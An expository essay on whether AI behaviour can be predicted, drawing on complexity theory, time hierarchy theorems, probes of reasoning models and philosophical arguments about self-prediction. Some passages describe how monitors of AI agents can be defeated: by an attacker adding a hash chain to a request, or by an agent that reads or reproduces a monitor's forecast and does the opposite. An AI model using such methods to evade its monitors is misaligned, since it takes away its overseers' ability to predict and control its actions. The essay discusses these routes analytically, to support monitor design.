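Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains that the answer to its title question will determine whether truly secure cryptography is possible. Heuristica is the universe that matters most for the spread of hardness, because there P ≠ NP is true but does not imply that typical inputs are hard. Nobody has ruled out that we live in it.

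Average-case hardness can spread from one distribution of inputs to another. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain this using a bounded version of the halting problem, in which the task is to decide whether a program that may make guesses as it runs has some sequence of guesses that makes it accept its input within a given number of steps. Levin and Impagliazzo proved that if any NP problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, then bounded halting is hard on average for random inputs. But this result assumes a problem that is already hard on average, so P ≠ NP is not enough, since it guarantees only worst-case hardness.

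The natural way to rule out Heuristica is to find a procedure like Lipton's for an NP-complete problem. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed in 1993, under standard assumptions, that this can't work if the procedure chooses all its random instances before seeing any answers, as Lipton's does, and draws each from the same distribution every time. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to procedures that choose all their instances in advance, however they choose them. These results don't rule out a procedure that uses earlier answers to choose later instances, or one that examines the code of the program that solves the problem on average.

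In 2021, Shuichi Hirahara proved a partial result about the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that includes NP. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average for every samplable distribution, then programs can solve all of them in the worst case in about 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. This is faster than trying all n-bit strings, but far slower than polynomial time. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026), Goldberg, Hu and colleagues show that the question of whether this bound can be lowered to polynomial time is equivalent to one about Kolmogorov complexity with time limits. They also prove that a common type of argument, one that would remain valid if all programs could call some extra subroutine, can't be used to answer it.

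### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed a stronger form of worst-case hardness called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), which is less than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c once n is large enough.

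However, the improvement grows very slowly with the number of variables. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden by the O, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat the algorithm that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

The refutation lowers the known worst-case difficulty of 3-SAT but leaves P versus NP open, so it doesn't determine whether we live in Heuristica. It also doesn't make Hirahara's theorem redundant, because it gives no faster algorithm for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that 3-SAT needs more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for every ε above zero. The new algorithm is consistent with this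 hypothesis, and many results that relied on the stronger one still hold under the weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents.

Researchers had believed the hypothesis partly because decades of work had produced no faster algorithm, and the episode does weaken that kind of evidence. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) cites the hypothesis's history to illustrate the limits of such experience, and notes that nobody has proved even that 3-SAT-like problems need more than a linear number of steps on a general-purpose machine. Fortnow still expects P ≠ NP to be true. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he adds that this could be so even if solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

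### A request that is hard to forecast

An AI agent can face a hard problem on ordinary-looking inputs even while these questions remain open. Suppose a language model can run code, and a user sends it a short text and asks it to apply the hash function SHA-256 to the text, then to the result, and so on for a billion applications, and report the first bit of the final result. SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits, and computer scientists call the sequence of results a hash chain. The model can finish the calculation in minutes on an ordinary computer. The self-prediction task is to forecast, before the code runs, whether the model will report 0 or 1.

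To see why this is hard, imagine that the hash function is a table that lists an independent random output for every possible input:

1. A forecaster who hasn't looked up the final step has no information about its result, so a forecast of the first bit is right half the time.
2. To look up the final step, the forecaster needs the output of the step before. That output is also random, and the chance of guessing all 256 bits is one in 2^256.
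3. The same applies to every earlier step. Unless the chain happens to repeat a string, which has a probability of less than one in 10^59, the forecaster must look up all billion steps in order. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the last.

The difficulty affects nearly every starting text. A forecaster that chose which texts to answer on would still be right only about half the time. A table of known results would help only if users often sent the same texts. Even a trillion stored results would cover only about one in 10^65 of the possible 256-bit starting strings.

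The forecaster has less time than the calculation needs. The behaviour is still decidable, since the code always finishes and running it gives the answer. It also doesn't depend on the forecast, so this isn't a diagonal input.

The argument is a proof only for the random table. SHA-256 has a short definition, so it isn't random, and nobody has proved that its chains have no shortcut. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) points out that cryptography in general relies on problems that people suspect, but haven't proved, are hard. Time hierarchy theorems prove that some calculations need a lot of time, but they don't apply to hash chains. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle this either, because P versus NP is about searching for solutions and computing a hash chain involves no search.

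Recent events give some reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to advise an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. That advice concerns encryption, and a shortcut through hash chains would be a separate discovery. But if someone found one, the forecasting task could suddenly become easy.

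The forecast is also hard only if the model computes the answer. A model without a code tool that always guesses "0" would be easy to predict, although its answers would be wrong half the time. Even with the tool, much of the model's behaviour remains predictable. It will probably agree to the request, run some code and reply with a single digit. A forecaster who gives each digit a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but couldn't predict the digit better than a coin toss.

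### How often this happens

Nobody appears to have published a count of real requests that contain a calculation like this. But hash functions are common in programming. Software uses them to check files for damage, and password systems often repeat a hash hundreds of thousands of times to slow down attackers. A coding agent also runs tests, simulations and searches whose results may be hard to predict.

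But an unpredictable result makes an agent's behaviour unpredictable only to the extent that the behaviour depends on it. If an agent calculates a file's hash and copies it into a report, we can't forecast the exact text of the report, but we may be confident that the agent won't delete the file. If the user instead asks the agent to delete the file when the first bit of a long hash chain is 1, forecasting the deletion is as hard as forecasting the bit. A developer could look for such cases by recording which of an agent's actions depend on the output of long-running code.

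Hard-to-predict requests would have to be fairly common to have much effect on average accuracy. If one request in 10,000 depended on a bit that the forecaster could only guess, guessing would add about one error per 20,000 requests. In Gondil's refusal experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in 4.3% of its forecasts. For coin-toss guesses to produce that many errors, about 8.6% of the requests would have to depend on something like a hash chain, and whether a model refuses a harmful request rarely depends on anything like that.

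The rate may not stay this low when someone wants the agent to be unpredictable. An attacker could add a hash chain to a request in one sentence and make the agent's action depend on a bit of the result. A monitor trying to predict the action could run the chain itself, if it has time, or block the action regardless of the bit.

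## Predicting a computation faster than it runs

If an agent's action depends on the final value of a hash chain, a monitor can predict the action correctly by computing the whole chain, but this takes as long as the agent does. Running a copy works for any system that is certain to finish, including a deployed language model. It is much harder to establish when a prediction can take less computation than the behaviour it predicts.

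### Finite models and unlimited memory

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a deployed model, the weights are fixed, the numbers have finite precision, and the developer limits how much text the model can take in and how long its reply can be. If a reply can have at most 10,000 tokens, the model runs its calculation at most 10,000 times, and each run takes a limited amount of arithmetic. A second copy with the same prompt and the same random numbers for picking tokens will produce the same reply and then stop. How such a model will reply to a given prompt is therefore always decidable.

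If a model uses random numbers to choose its outputs and refuses a request in 70% of runs, a forecast made before it draws those numbers can be right at most 70% of the time on average.

Removing the limit on reply length doesn't by itself make a model's behaviour undecidable. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a deterministic model that reads a limited amount of text at a time is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, sees a window of only the latest 4,096 and always picks the most probable next one. There are about 10^20,480 possible windows. If a window recurs, the model will repeat everything that followed it, so within that many tokens it must either stop or enter a loop.

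Undecidability returns if the memory is unlimited. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external store that can hold any number of named pieces of text. The combined system repeats three steps:

1. It retrieves the next prompt from the store and inserts the symbol at the current position on a simulated tape.
2. The model replies with a short string that specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next.
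3. A simple pattern-matching routine carries out these instructions in the store.

The prompts correspond to the states of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. One state ignores the symbol it reads, so the model only has to respond correctly to 29 prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model got every one right. The combined system can therefore run any program, and no algorithm can determine for every starting tape whether the system will halt. The model itself was finite and rather fragile. Schuurmans had to word the prompts carefully and couldn't get the model to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably.

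*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model without external memory can also simulate a universal Turing machine if its written reasoning may grow without limit, because the text it has already written can serve as the tape. Real systems are all finite, since their storage and the length of their replies are limited. But an agent with a terabyte of storage has so many possible configurations that waiting for one to recur would take far too long, so in practice a predictor is limited by time.

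### The diagonal argument with a time limit

The diagonal argument also works against predictors with limited time. Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1, together with an input, and forecasts the output within t steps. We can build a contrarian program D, which takes the text of a program p as its input:

1. D runs P to forecast what p will output when given its own text.
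2. If the forecast is 0, D outputs 1. Otherwise, D outputs 0.

When D runs on its own text, it outputs the opposite of P's forecast. It needs at most t steps to run P and a few more to reverse the result, so P is wrong about a program that runs only slightly longer than P does.

Unlike the contrarian program in the halting theorem, D always stops, and anyone can find its output by running it. P fails because it has to answer before it could finish running D. A slower predictor could run D to the end and predict it correctly, but the contrarian program built from that slower predictor would take slightly longer than that predictor to run. No predictor can therefore be both faster than every program it predicts and always right.

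### Time hierarchy theorems

D is hard only for the predictor inside it. A time hierarchy theorem is stronger because its proof constructs a single problem that no fast program solves. *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Hastad, 1997) gives a short version of the construction. The input is a string x of length n that begins with the text of some machine M. The answer is 1 if a simulation of M on x finishes within U(n) steps and outputs 0. Otherwise it is 0.

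The simulation solves this problem in about U(n) steps, and no machine can solve it much faster. If a machine answered much faster on inputs that begin with its own text, the simulation would have time to finish, and the correct answer would be the opposite of the machine's output, so the machine would be wrong.

The simulation has some overhead, because one fixed machine has to imitate machines with any number of tapes. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can imitate m steps of a machine with more tapes in at most a constant times m log m steps. This leads to the usual statement of the theorem. Let T(n) and U(n) be time limits that a program can itself calculate quickly, with T(n) greater than n. If

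T(n) log T(n) / U(n) → 0 as n grows,

then some problem is solvable in a constant times U(n) steps, but no machine solves it within T(n) steps on every input. For example, some problems are solvable in n³ steps but not in n². Juris Hartmanis and Stearns had proved a weaker version in 1965, in which U(n) was the square of T(n).

The proof guarantees hardness only for inputs that begin with the fast machine's text, and these are rare. If that text and its end marker take up 1,000 bits, only one input in 2^1000 begins with them.

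Other constructions make nearly every input hard. Michael Rabin proved in 1960 that for any computable time limit, some problem takes every program at least that long to solve on all but finitely many inputs. The hierarchy theorems in *A note on almost-everywhere-complex sets and separating deterministic-time-complexity classes* (Geske, Huynh and Seiferas, 1991) use problems with this property.

Researchers have also proved hierarchy theorems for average time. These needed finer definitions than Levin's, which distinguishes polynomial from longer running times but can't separate n² from n³. Reischuk and Schindelhauer developed one in *Precise Average Case Complexity* (1993). In *Fine separation of average time complexity classes* (1996), Cai and Selman proved an average-time hierarchy as fine as the worst-case one. Schuler also proved tight hierarchies for average time and memory in *Structure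 in Average Case Complexity* (1995).

These results still allow fast prediction in some cases, because a problem can be slow to solve on nearly every input and yet easy to guess. Goldmann and colleagues give an explicit example. The input is a short string x and a long string y, and the question is whether some very short program turns y into x within a time limit. Any program that always answers correctly must be slow on nearly all inputs. But there are far more possible strings x than very short programs, so the answer is nearly always no. In one version with a million-bit input, x has 19 bits and so 524,288 possible values, but fewer than 32 programs are short enough to qualify. A predictor that instantly answers "no" every time is therefore wrong on fewer than one input in 16,000.

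The theorems also concern problems that mathematicians constructed to be hard. Goldmann and colleagues acknowledge that such functions are sometimes "unnatural". The first construction is hard because it runs other programs and returns a different answer from theirs, which a chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request normally doesn't do. To apply a hierarchy theorem to a particular model, we would have to show that forecasting its replies would solve one of the constructed problems. This may be possible for an agent that runs any code it receives, since a user could send it the code for such a problem. But that proof wouldn't show that the agent's replies to other requests are hard to forecast.

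### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if its state after a million steps can't be found much faster than by working through all million steps. He has argued since the 1980s that such processes are common in nature, not only in constructed problems. If language models were irreducible in this sense, running them would be the only way to predict them in full detail.

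Much of Wolfram's evidence comes from cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some quickly settle into simple patterns, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complicated rules are irreducible. Rule 110 is known to be universal, but nobody has proved irreducibility for most of the others.

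Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that scientists rarely need every detail. They tried to replace each automaton with a coarser one that describes only some of its features. Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives each block a single symbol. It succeeds if there is a rule that, applied once to these symbols, always gives the same result as running the original automaton for N steps and then converting its blocks to symbols.

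Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. But if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and record only whether all three are 1, the records follow rule 128 exactly. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the step before. A run of L ones therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so after t steps it has length L − 2t or has disappeared. We can calculate the coarse pattern a million steps ahead with one subtraction per run, although there may be no shortcut for predicting the fine details.

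Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They don't know whether these rules have no coarse description or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

But not all of the 240 are complicated automata that became predictable. Many of the rules were simple to begin with, and some of the coarse descriptions are as complicated as the original. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 symbols, which hardly helps. They also found a completely predictable description, but it contains almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so if we record only which blocks of five cells contain it, we will find none after the first step. They call this prediction trivial.

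*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale, but that description may leave out nearly everything of interest. The researchers looked for any feature that followed a simple rule, whereas someone who wants to predict an AI system usually starts with a particular feature, such as whether it will delete a file.

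Still, the work shows that a system's behaviour can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The automaton as a whole is universal, but anyone who needs only the digits can calculate them directly. Whether a language model's decisions are more like the predictable digits or the irreducible letters is an empirical question.

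### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models provide a way to test this because they often write thousands of tokens before they answer. If a program can identify the final answer from the model's state near the start, it has predicted the result before the computation finishes.

The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to extract information from a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It records the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, and averages them separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and those it goes on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

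In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate probe, which combines activations from many tokens, to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual exam questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice correctly 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the response. A probe that used only one token's activations scored 31.85%, and one trained on random labels scored 28.24%, which is about chance.

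On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average fell to 67.77% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS. Accuracy was near chance at first and rose gradually as the models reasoned. These averages include positions near the end of the reasoning, where the answer is easy to identify, so they overstate how well the probe predicts from the start.

Probes are much less able to predict a model's answer early when the task needs a fixed sequence of steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve tasks, including parity, in which the model counted through a list in writing to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer stayed at about 0.5, which is chance level, until the last digit, then jumped to 0.94. A smaller model that the researchers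 had trained on these tasks showed the same pattern, jumping from 0.51 to 0.97. By contrast, on commonsense questions and MMLU, the probe did better than chance within the first few tokens.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar range in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model. They used two lenses, which convert the activations at one layer into a ranking of words, as if the model had to produce a word at that point. Using only questions the model answered correctly, they checked whether, before the reasoning began, either lens ranked the answer first at any layer. The table gives each lens's results.

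| Type of question | Answer ranked first before any reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89% and 92% |
| Following several steps in order | 53% and 63% |
| Combining two facts | 39% and 43% |
| Arranging objects from clues | 7% and 5% |

A plausible wrong answer came first at most 5% of the time for the first three types, but 16–20% for the ordering puzzles. The lenses therefore gave no sign that the model had solved those puzzles in advance.

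Decisions about actions can also form at different times. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act or abstain, and found that the decision became readable only at the end of the reasoning. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and reached 0.976 at the end.

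### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe can read an answer from a model's activations without having detected a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain information about that name. They tested this on artificial puzzles in which the reasoning mentions several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained at the same positions to identify the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

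The timing also supported this. Sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, a probe could identify it only at chance level. One token before, the probe was right 85.7% of the time, but a forecast that late saves almost no computation. The problem doesn't explain every early reading, though. When Han and colleagues used a different kind of probe on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate.

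Even an answer that is present early may have no effect on what the model does. For example, Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" and again at the last token of the question. In 40 such questions, they edited the activations to replace one state with another. The edit at the city's name changed the answer to the new state's capital 92% of the time, but the edit at the last token did so at most 8% of the time. They didn't run this test on the answers that were readable before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues did test tool decisions, and changing the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark.

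For forecasting, however, a signal only has to be reliable, whether or not it causes the behaviour.

### How much reasoning can be skipped

The most direct test is to stop the reasoning early and see how often the answer is still correct. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as their probe was 95% confident, and used the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the original accuracy, but saved only 50% of the tokens.

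Skipping the reasoning altogether works much less often. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then made it answer at once if their probe was confident enough. With a strict threshold, the model skipped the rest of its reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the parity questions. The average across all twelve tasks was only 2.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Qwen3-32B wrote more than 7,000 tokens per question on average, so each successful skip saved a lot of computation.

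*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looked for the point after which reasoning no longer helps determine the answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, that point came roughly 85% of the way through. On logical deduction, it came between 70% of the way through and the end, depending on the model. Only the last part of the reasoning therefore seems unnecessary on such tasks.

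A probe that is accurate on average can also make confident mistakes. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. Their probe at first weakly predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had considered each option. At the 38th step, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's forecast changed. Stopping at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

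An answer can have a shortcut even when a probe predicts it no better than chance. In a parity question, for example, all the digits are in the prompt, and a few lines of code can count them far faster than the model can write out its reasoning. The probe fails because Qwen3-32B hasn't yet worked out the answer in a form that the probe can read. A predictor that calculates the answer from the question can therefore succeed where one that reads the model's activations cannot, provided that the model counts correctly.

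## When a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts

A program that forecasts a language model's answer to a parity question by counting the digits does not affect that answer, but other forecasts do affect the behaviour they predict. If the predicted system learns the forecast in time and does the opposite, or someone with influence over the system makes it do so, a diagonal input has occurred in practice. Extra computing power may not help the predictor then, because the right answer changes with the forecast.

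### How a forecast reaches the system

Suppose a monitor forecasts whether an AI agent will delete a file. The agent might read the forecast in a log that the monitor writes to. A user could also paste the forecast into the conversation and ask the agent to delete the file only if the monitor predicted that it wouldn't. A model that forecasts its own behaviour and then acts in the same conversation can also see the forecast. Gondil's refusal experiment prevented the model from seeing its forecasts when it acted by sending each request in a fresh conversation.

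Other people can also react to a prediction and change the outcome. If a company blocks every action that its monitor forecasts will be harmful, none of those actions causes harm, so even a perfect monitor will seem to have raised only false alarms. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The insurer announces no prediction, but the driver can infer one from the refusal, and may drive more carefully and avoid the expected accident.

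Some reactions make a forecast come true. If depositors hear that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A model that has just written that it will refuse a request might likewise refuse partly because it wrote that. Fine-tuning a model to predict itself can also alter the behaviour it is learning to predict. Only a reaction that goes against the forecast produces a diagonal input, and many forecasts provoke no reaction at all, such as an astronomer's prediction of Jupiter's position.

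### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

Philosophers discussed this problem long before there were language models, mainly because it seemed to matter for free will. In a 1950 article on indeterminism in physics, Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future, even if the present determines everything that happens later. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in the article. In two of them, Popper argues that a machine can't describe its own act of describing and that it can't contain enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. In the third, he uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could return an error message whenever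 it received such a question, and the error message would be easy to predict.

In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink writes that Popper's intuition seems to rest on a series of provisional predictions. Each prediction changes the machine, so the next must allow for that change, but the new prediction changes the machine again. Fink objects that we might be able to solve directly for a prediction that already includes its own effect. Self-description doesn't have to go on forever. The sentence "This sentence has five words" describes itself correctly, and some programs print their own source code.

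Popper nevertheless kept the conclusion. In a 1957 preface quoted in the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he claims to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He adds that this doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction.

In *Man as a Mechanism*, Donald MacKay (1960) imagines a scientist who knows everything about a man's brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the description concerns the man's breathing, reading it may excite him and change how fast he breathes. The scientist can allow for this and find a description that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay argues that the scientist can't do this if the description concerns the part of the brain that will take it in, because the brain would already have to be in the state that the description is about to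 produce. The man would therefore be wrong to believe such a description, although an onlooker who kept it secret could rely on it. MacKay calls the description logically indeterminate for the man.

This doesn't show that the method used for breathing must fail. The scientist could describe the brain as it will be after the man has read the description, if some description produces exactly the state it describes. Whether one exists depends on how the brain reacts. Rummens and Cuypers also reject MacKay's notion of truth, under which a forecast is true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. By that standard, a forecast that a party will surprise its guest could never be true, since it would fail if someone told the guest.

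### Scriven's contrarian chooser

Scriven describes a case in which the reaction to any forecast would make it false. A chooser has several options and wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything that follows from it before choosing. If the information implies that the chooser will take a certain option, the chooser works this out and takes another, so the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information either contains an error or implies no prediction.

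Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor here, because the chooser can reproduce it without seeing it. Scriven notes that one could easily program a computer to behave like this.

An onlooker who knows that the chooser always avoids the forecast option still can't always predict the choice. If there are 100 options, 99 remain. Scriven adds that the number of predictors a chooser can defeat at once must be smaller than the number of options, because otherwise the predictors could cover every option between them. With only two options, for example, a chooser can't defeat two predictors who make opposite forecasts.

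Scriven proposes an experiment to show that people can do the opposite of any forecast. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is one in 1,024.

### Whether both sides can finish calculating

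*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, argues that Scriven tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor must be able to finish the forecast, since otherwise the failure shows only that this predictor needed a better computer. The chooser must be able to reproduce the forecast. But the predictor's calculation has to take account of the chooser's, which in turn reproduces the predictor's. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts with which both can finish.

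If only the predictor finishes calculating, the chooser never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some chooser who escapes it, and that every chooser has some predictor who succeeds. Scriven wanted to conclude that a single chooser escapes every predictor, which reverses the order of the quantifiers in the first claim. The popular misreading of the halting theorem makes the same mistake. The contrarian program with a time limit likewise defeats only some predictors.

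Lewis and Richardson consider one way to help the predictor and one way to help the chooser. The predictor might make a forecast and then reverse it, but this fails because the chooser reproduces whichever forecast is final. The chooser might instead have unlimited computing time, which would let it escape every predictor with a finite limit. But if choosers can be unlimited, so can predictors, and when both are unlimited, neither ever finishes calculating unless the hidden premise is true. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

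Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed doesn't matter if the predictor has to commit to a forecast by a fixed time and the chooser then sees it. A very fast predictor could delay its forecast until the chooser had no time left to react, but that would hardly count as a prediction. Knowing more doesn't help either. Suppose the options are 0 and 1, and the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no consistent forecast. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the chooser will pick 1, but if the predictor printed 1, the chooser would pick 0. An observer whose forecast doesn't influence the chooser can easily predict the action.

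Both replies matter for AI systems, but in different situations. To reproduce a secret forecast, an agent needs a copy of the monitor, the same data and enough time, so a developer can prevent this by withholding any one of them. An agent that can read the forecast needs almost no computation to defy it, so the remedy is to hide the forecast from the agent.

### A limit on average accuracy

We can calculate how much diagonal inputs reduce a predictor's accuracy. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, and in a share δ of cases the system does the opposite of the forecast. If the system sees the forecast, the predictor is wrong in all these cases. Even if it is right in all the others,

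accuracy ≤ 1 − δ.

The predictor can do better by making its forecast partly random. Suppose it forecasts "yes" with probability q, and the system knows q but can't see the forecast itself. This could happen if the system has a copy of the predictor but not of the random numbers it uses. The system can then do whatever the predictor is less likely to forecast, so the forecast is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The best the predictor can do is to set q to 1/2, which makes it right half the time. Over all cases,

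accuracy ≤ (1 − δ) + δ/2 = 1 − δ/2.

| Share of cases that go against the forecast (δ) | Highest accuracy if the forecast is visible | Highest accuracy if only its probabilities are visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |

If the system can learn neither the forecast nor its probabilities, it can't react to them, so this limit disappears. With n options instead of two, a predictor that chooses its forecast at random is right in 1/n of such cases. Scriven reached the same figure for a predictor facing a chooser who picks at random among n options.

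A predictor that is allowed to abstain can avoid these errors, but only if it recognises the cases in which the system would act contrary to its forecast.

Nobody appears to have measured δ for a deployed AI system. If an agent seldom sees forecasts about itself and seldom has a reason to defy them, δ will be tiny, and the predictor's ordinary mistakes will matter far more. An attacker who can show the agent each forecast and instruct it to do the opposite could bring δ close to 1 on the requests they care about. Forecasts shown to the agent would then nearly always be wrong on those requests, however good the predictor was on others.

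### When a published forecast can be correct

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecaster can often correct a forecast for the effect of publishing it. Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani mainly about market prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains their argument using the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the result, and R describes how the result depends on the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and it remains correct after the predicted system reacts to it.

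Suppose a candidate would win 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters like to help the underdog, so each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate 0.6 points, and each point below 50% adds 0.6 points. Then

R(P) = 58 − 0.6(P − 50).

If the pollster published the original figure of 58%, the result would be 53.2% and the forecast would be wrong. But a forecast of 55% would be right, because 58 − 0.6 × 5 = 55.

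Both proofs use a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In its simplest form, it applies to any continuous function R (one without jumps) that turns each number from 0 to 100 into a number in that range. The difference R(P) − P can't be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 100, because R(P) is always between 0 and 100. Since the difference never jumps, it must be zero for some P in the range, and that P is a fixed point. The full theorem covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

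Scriven objected that voters' response to a forecast may well jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 54% of voters support a candidate, but 6% of all voters desert the candidate if a forecast puts that support above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 54%, so no forecast is correct. If only 3% of voters deserted, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

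Jumps matter less when many people react at different points. If each of a million voters switches sides at a slightly different forecast, the vote total changes in tiny steps, and at least one possible forecast is wrong by no more than the largest step. A single agent making one decision doesn't smooth out its response this way. If the forecast is yes or no and the agent responds predictably, it has four possible responses: always yes, always no, the same as the forecast, or the opposite. All but the last allow a correct forecast. Of the two responses that depend on the forecast, one makes every forecast correct, although Rummens and Cuypers regard self-consistent forecasts as exceptional in such cases.

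### Finding the right forecast

A fixed point may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe the forecast, and may never learn this. According to Scriven, Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing how the voters would have voted without the forecast and how they respond to it, neither of which the voters know themselves. A single rich contrarian who discovered both could make the forecast fail.

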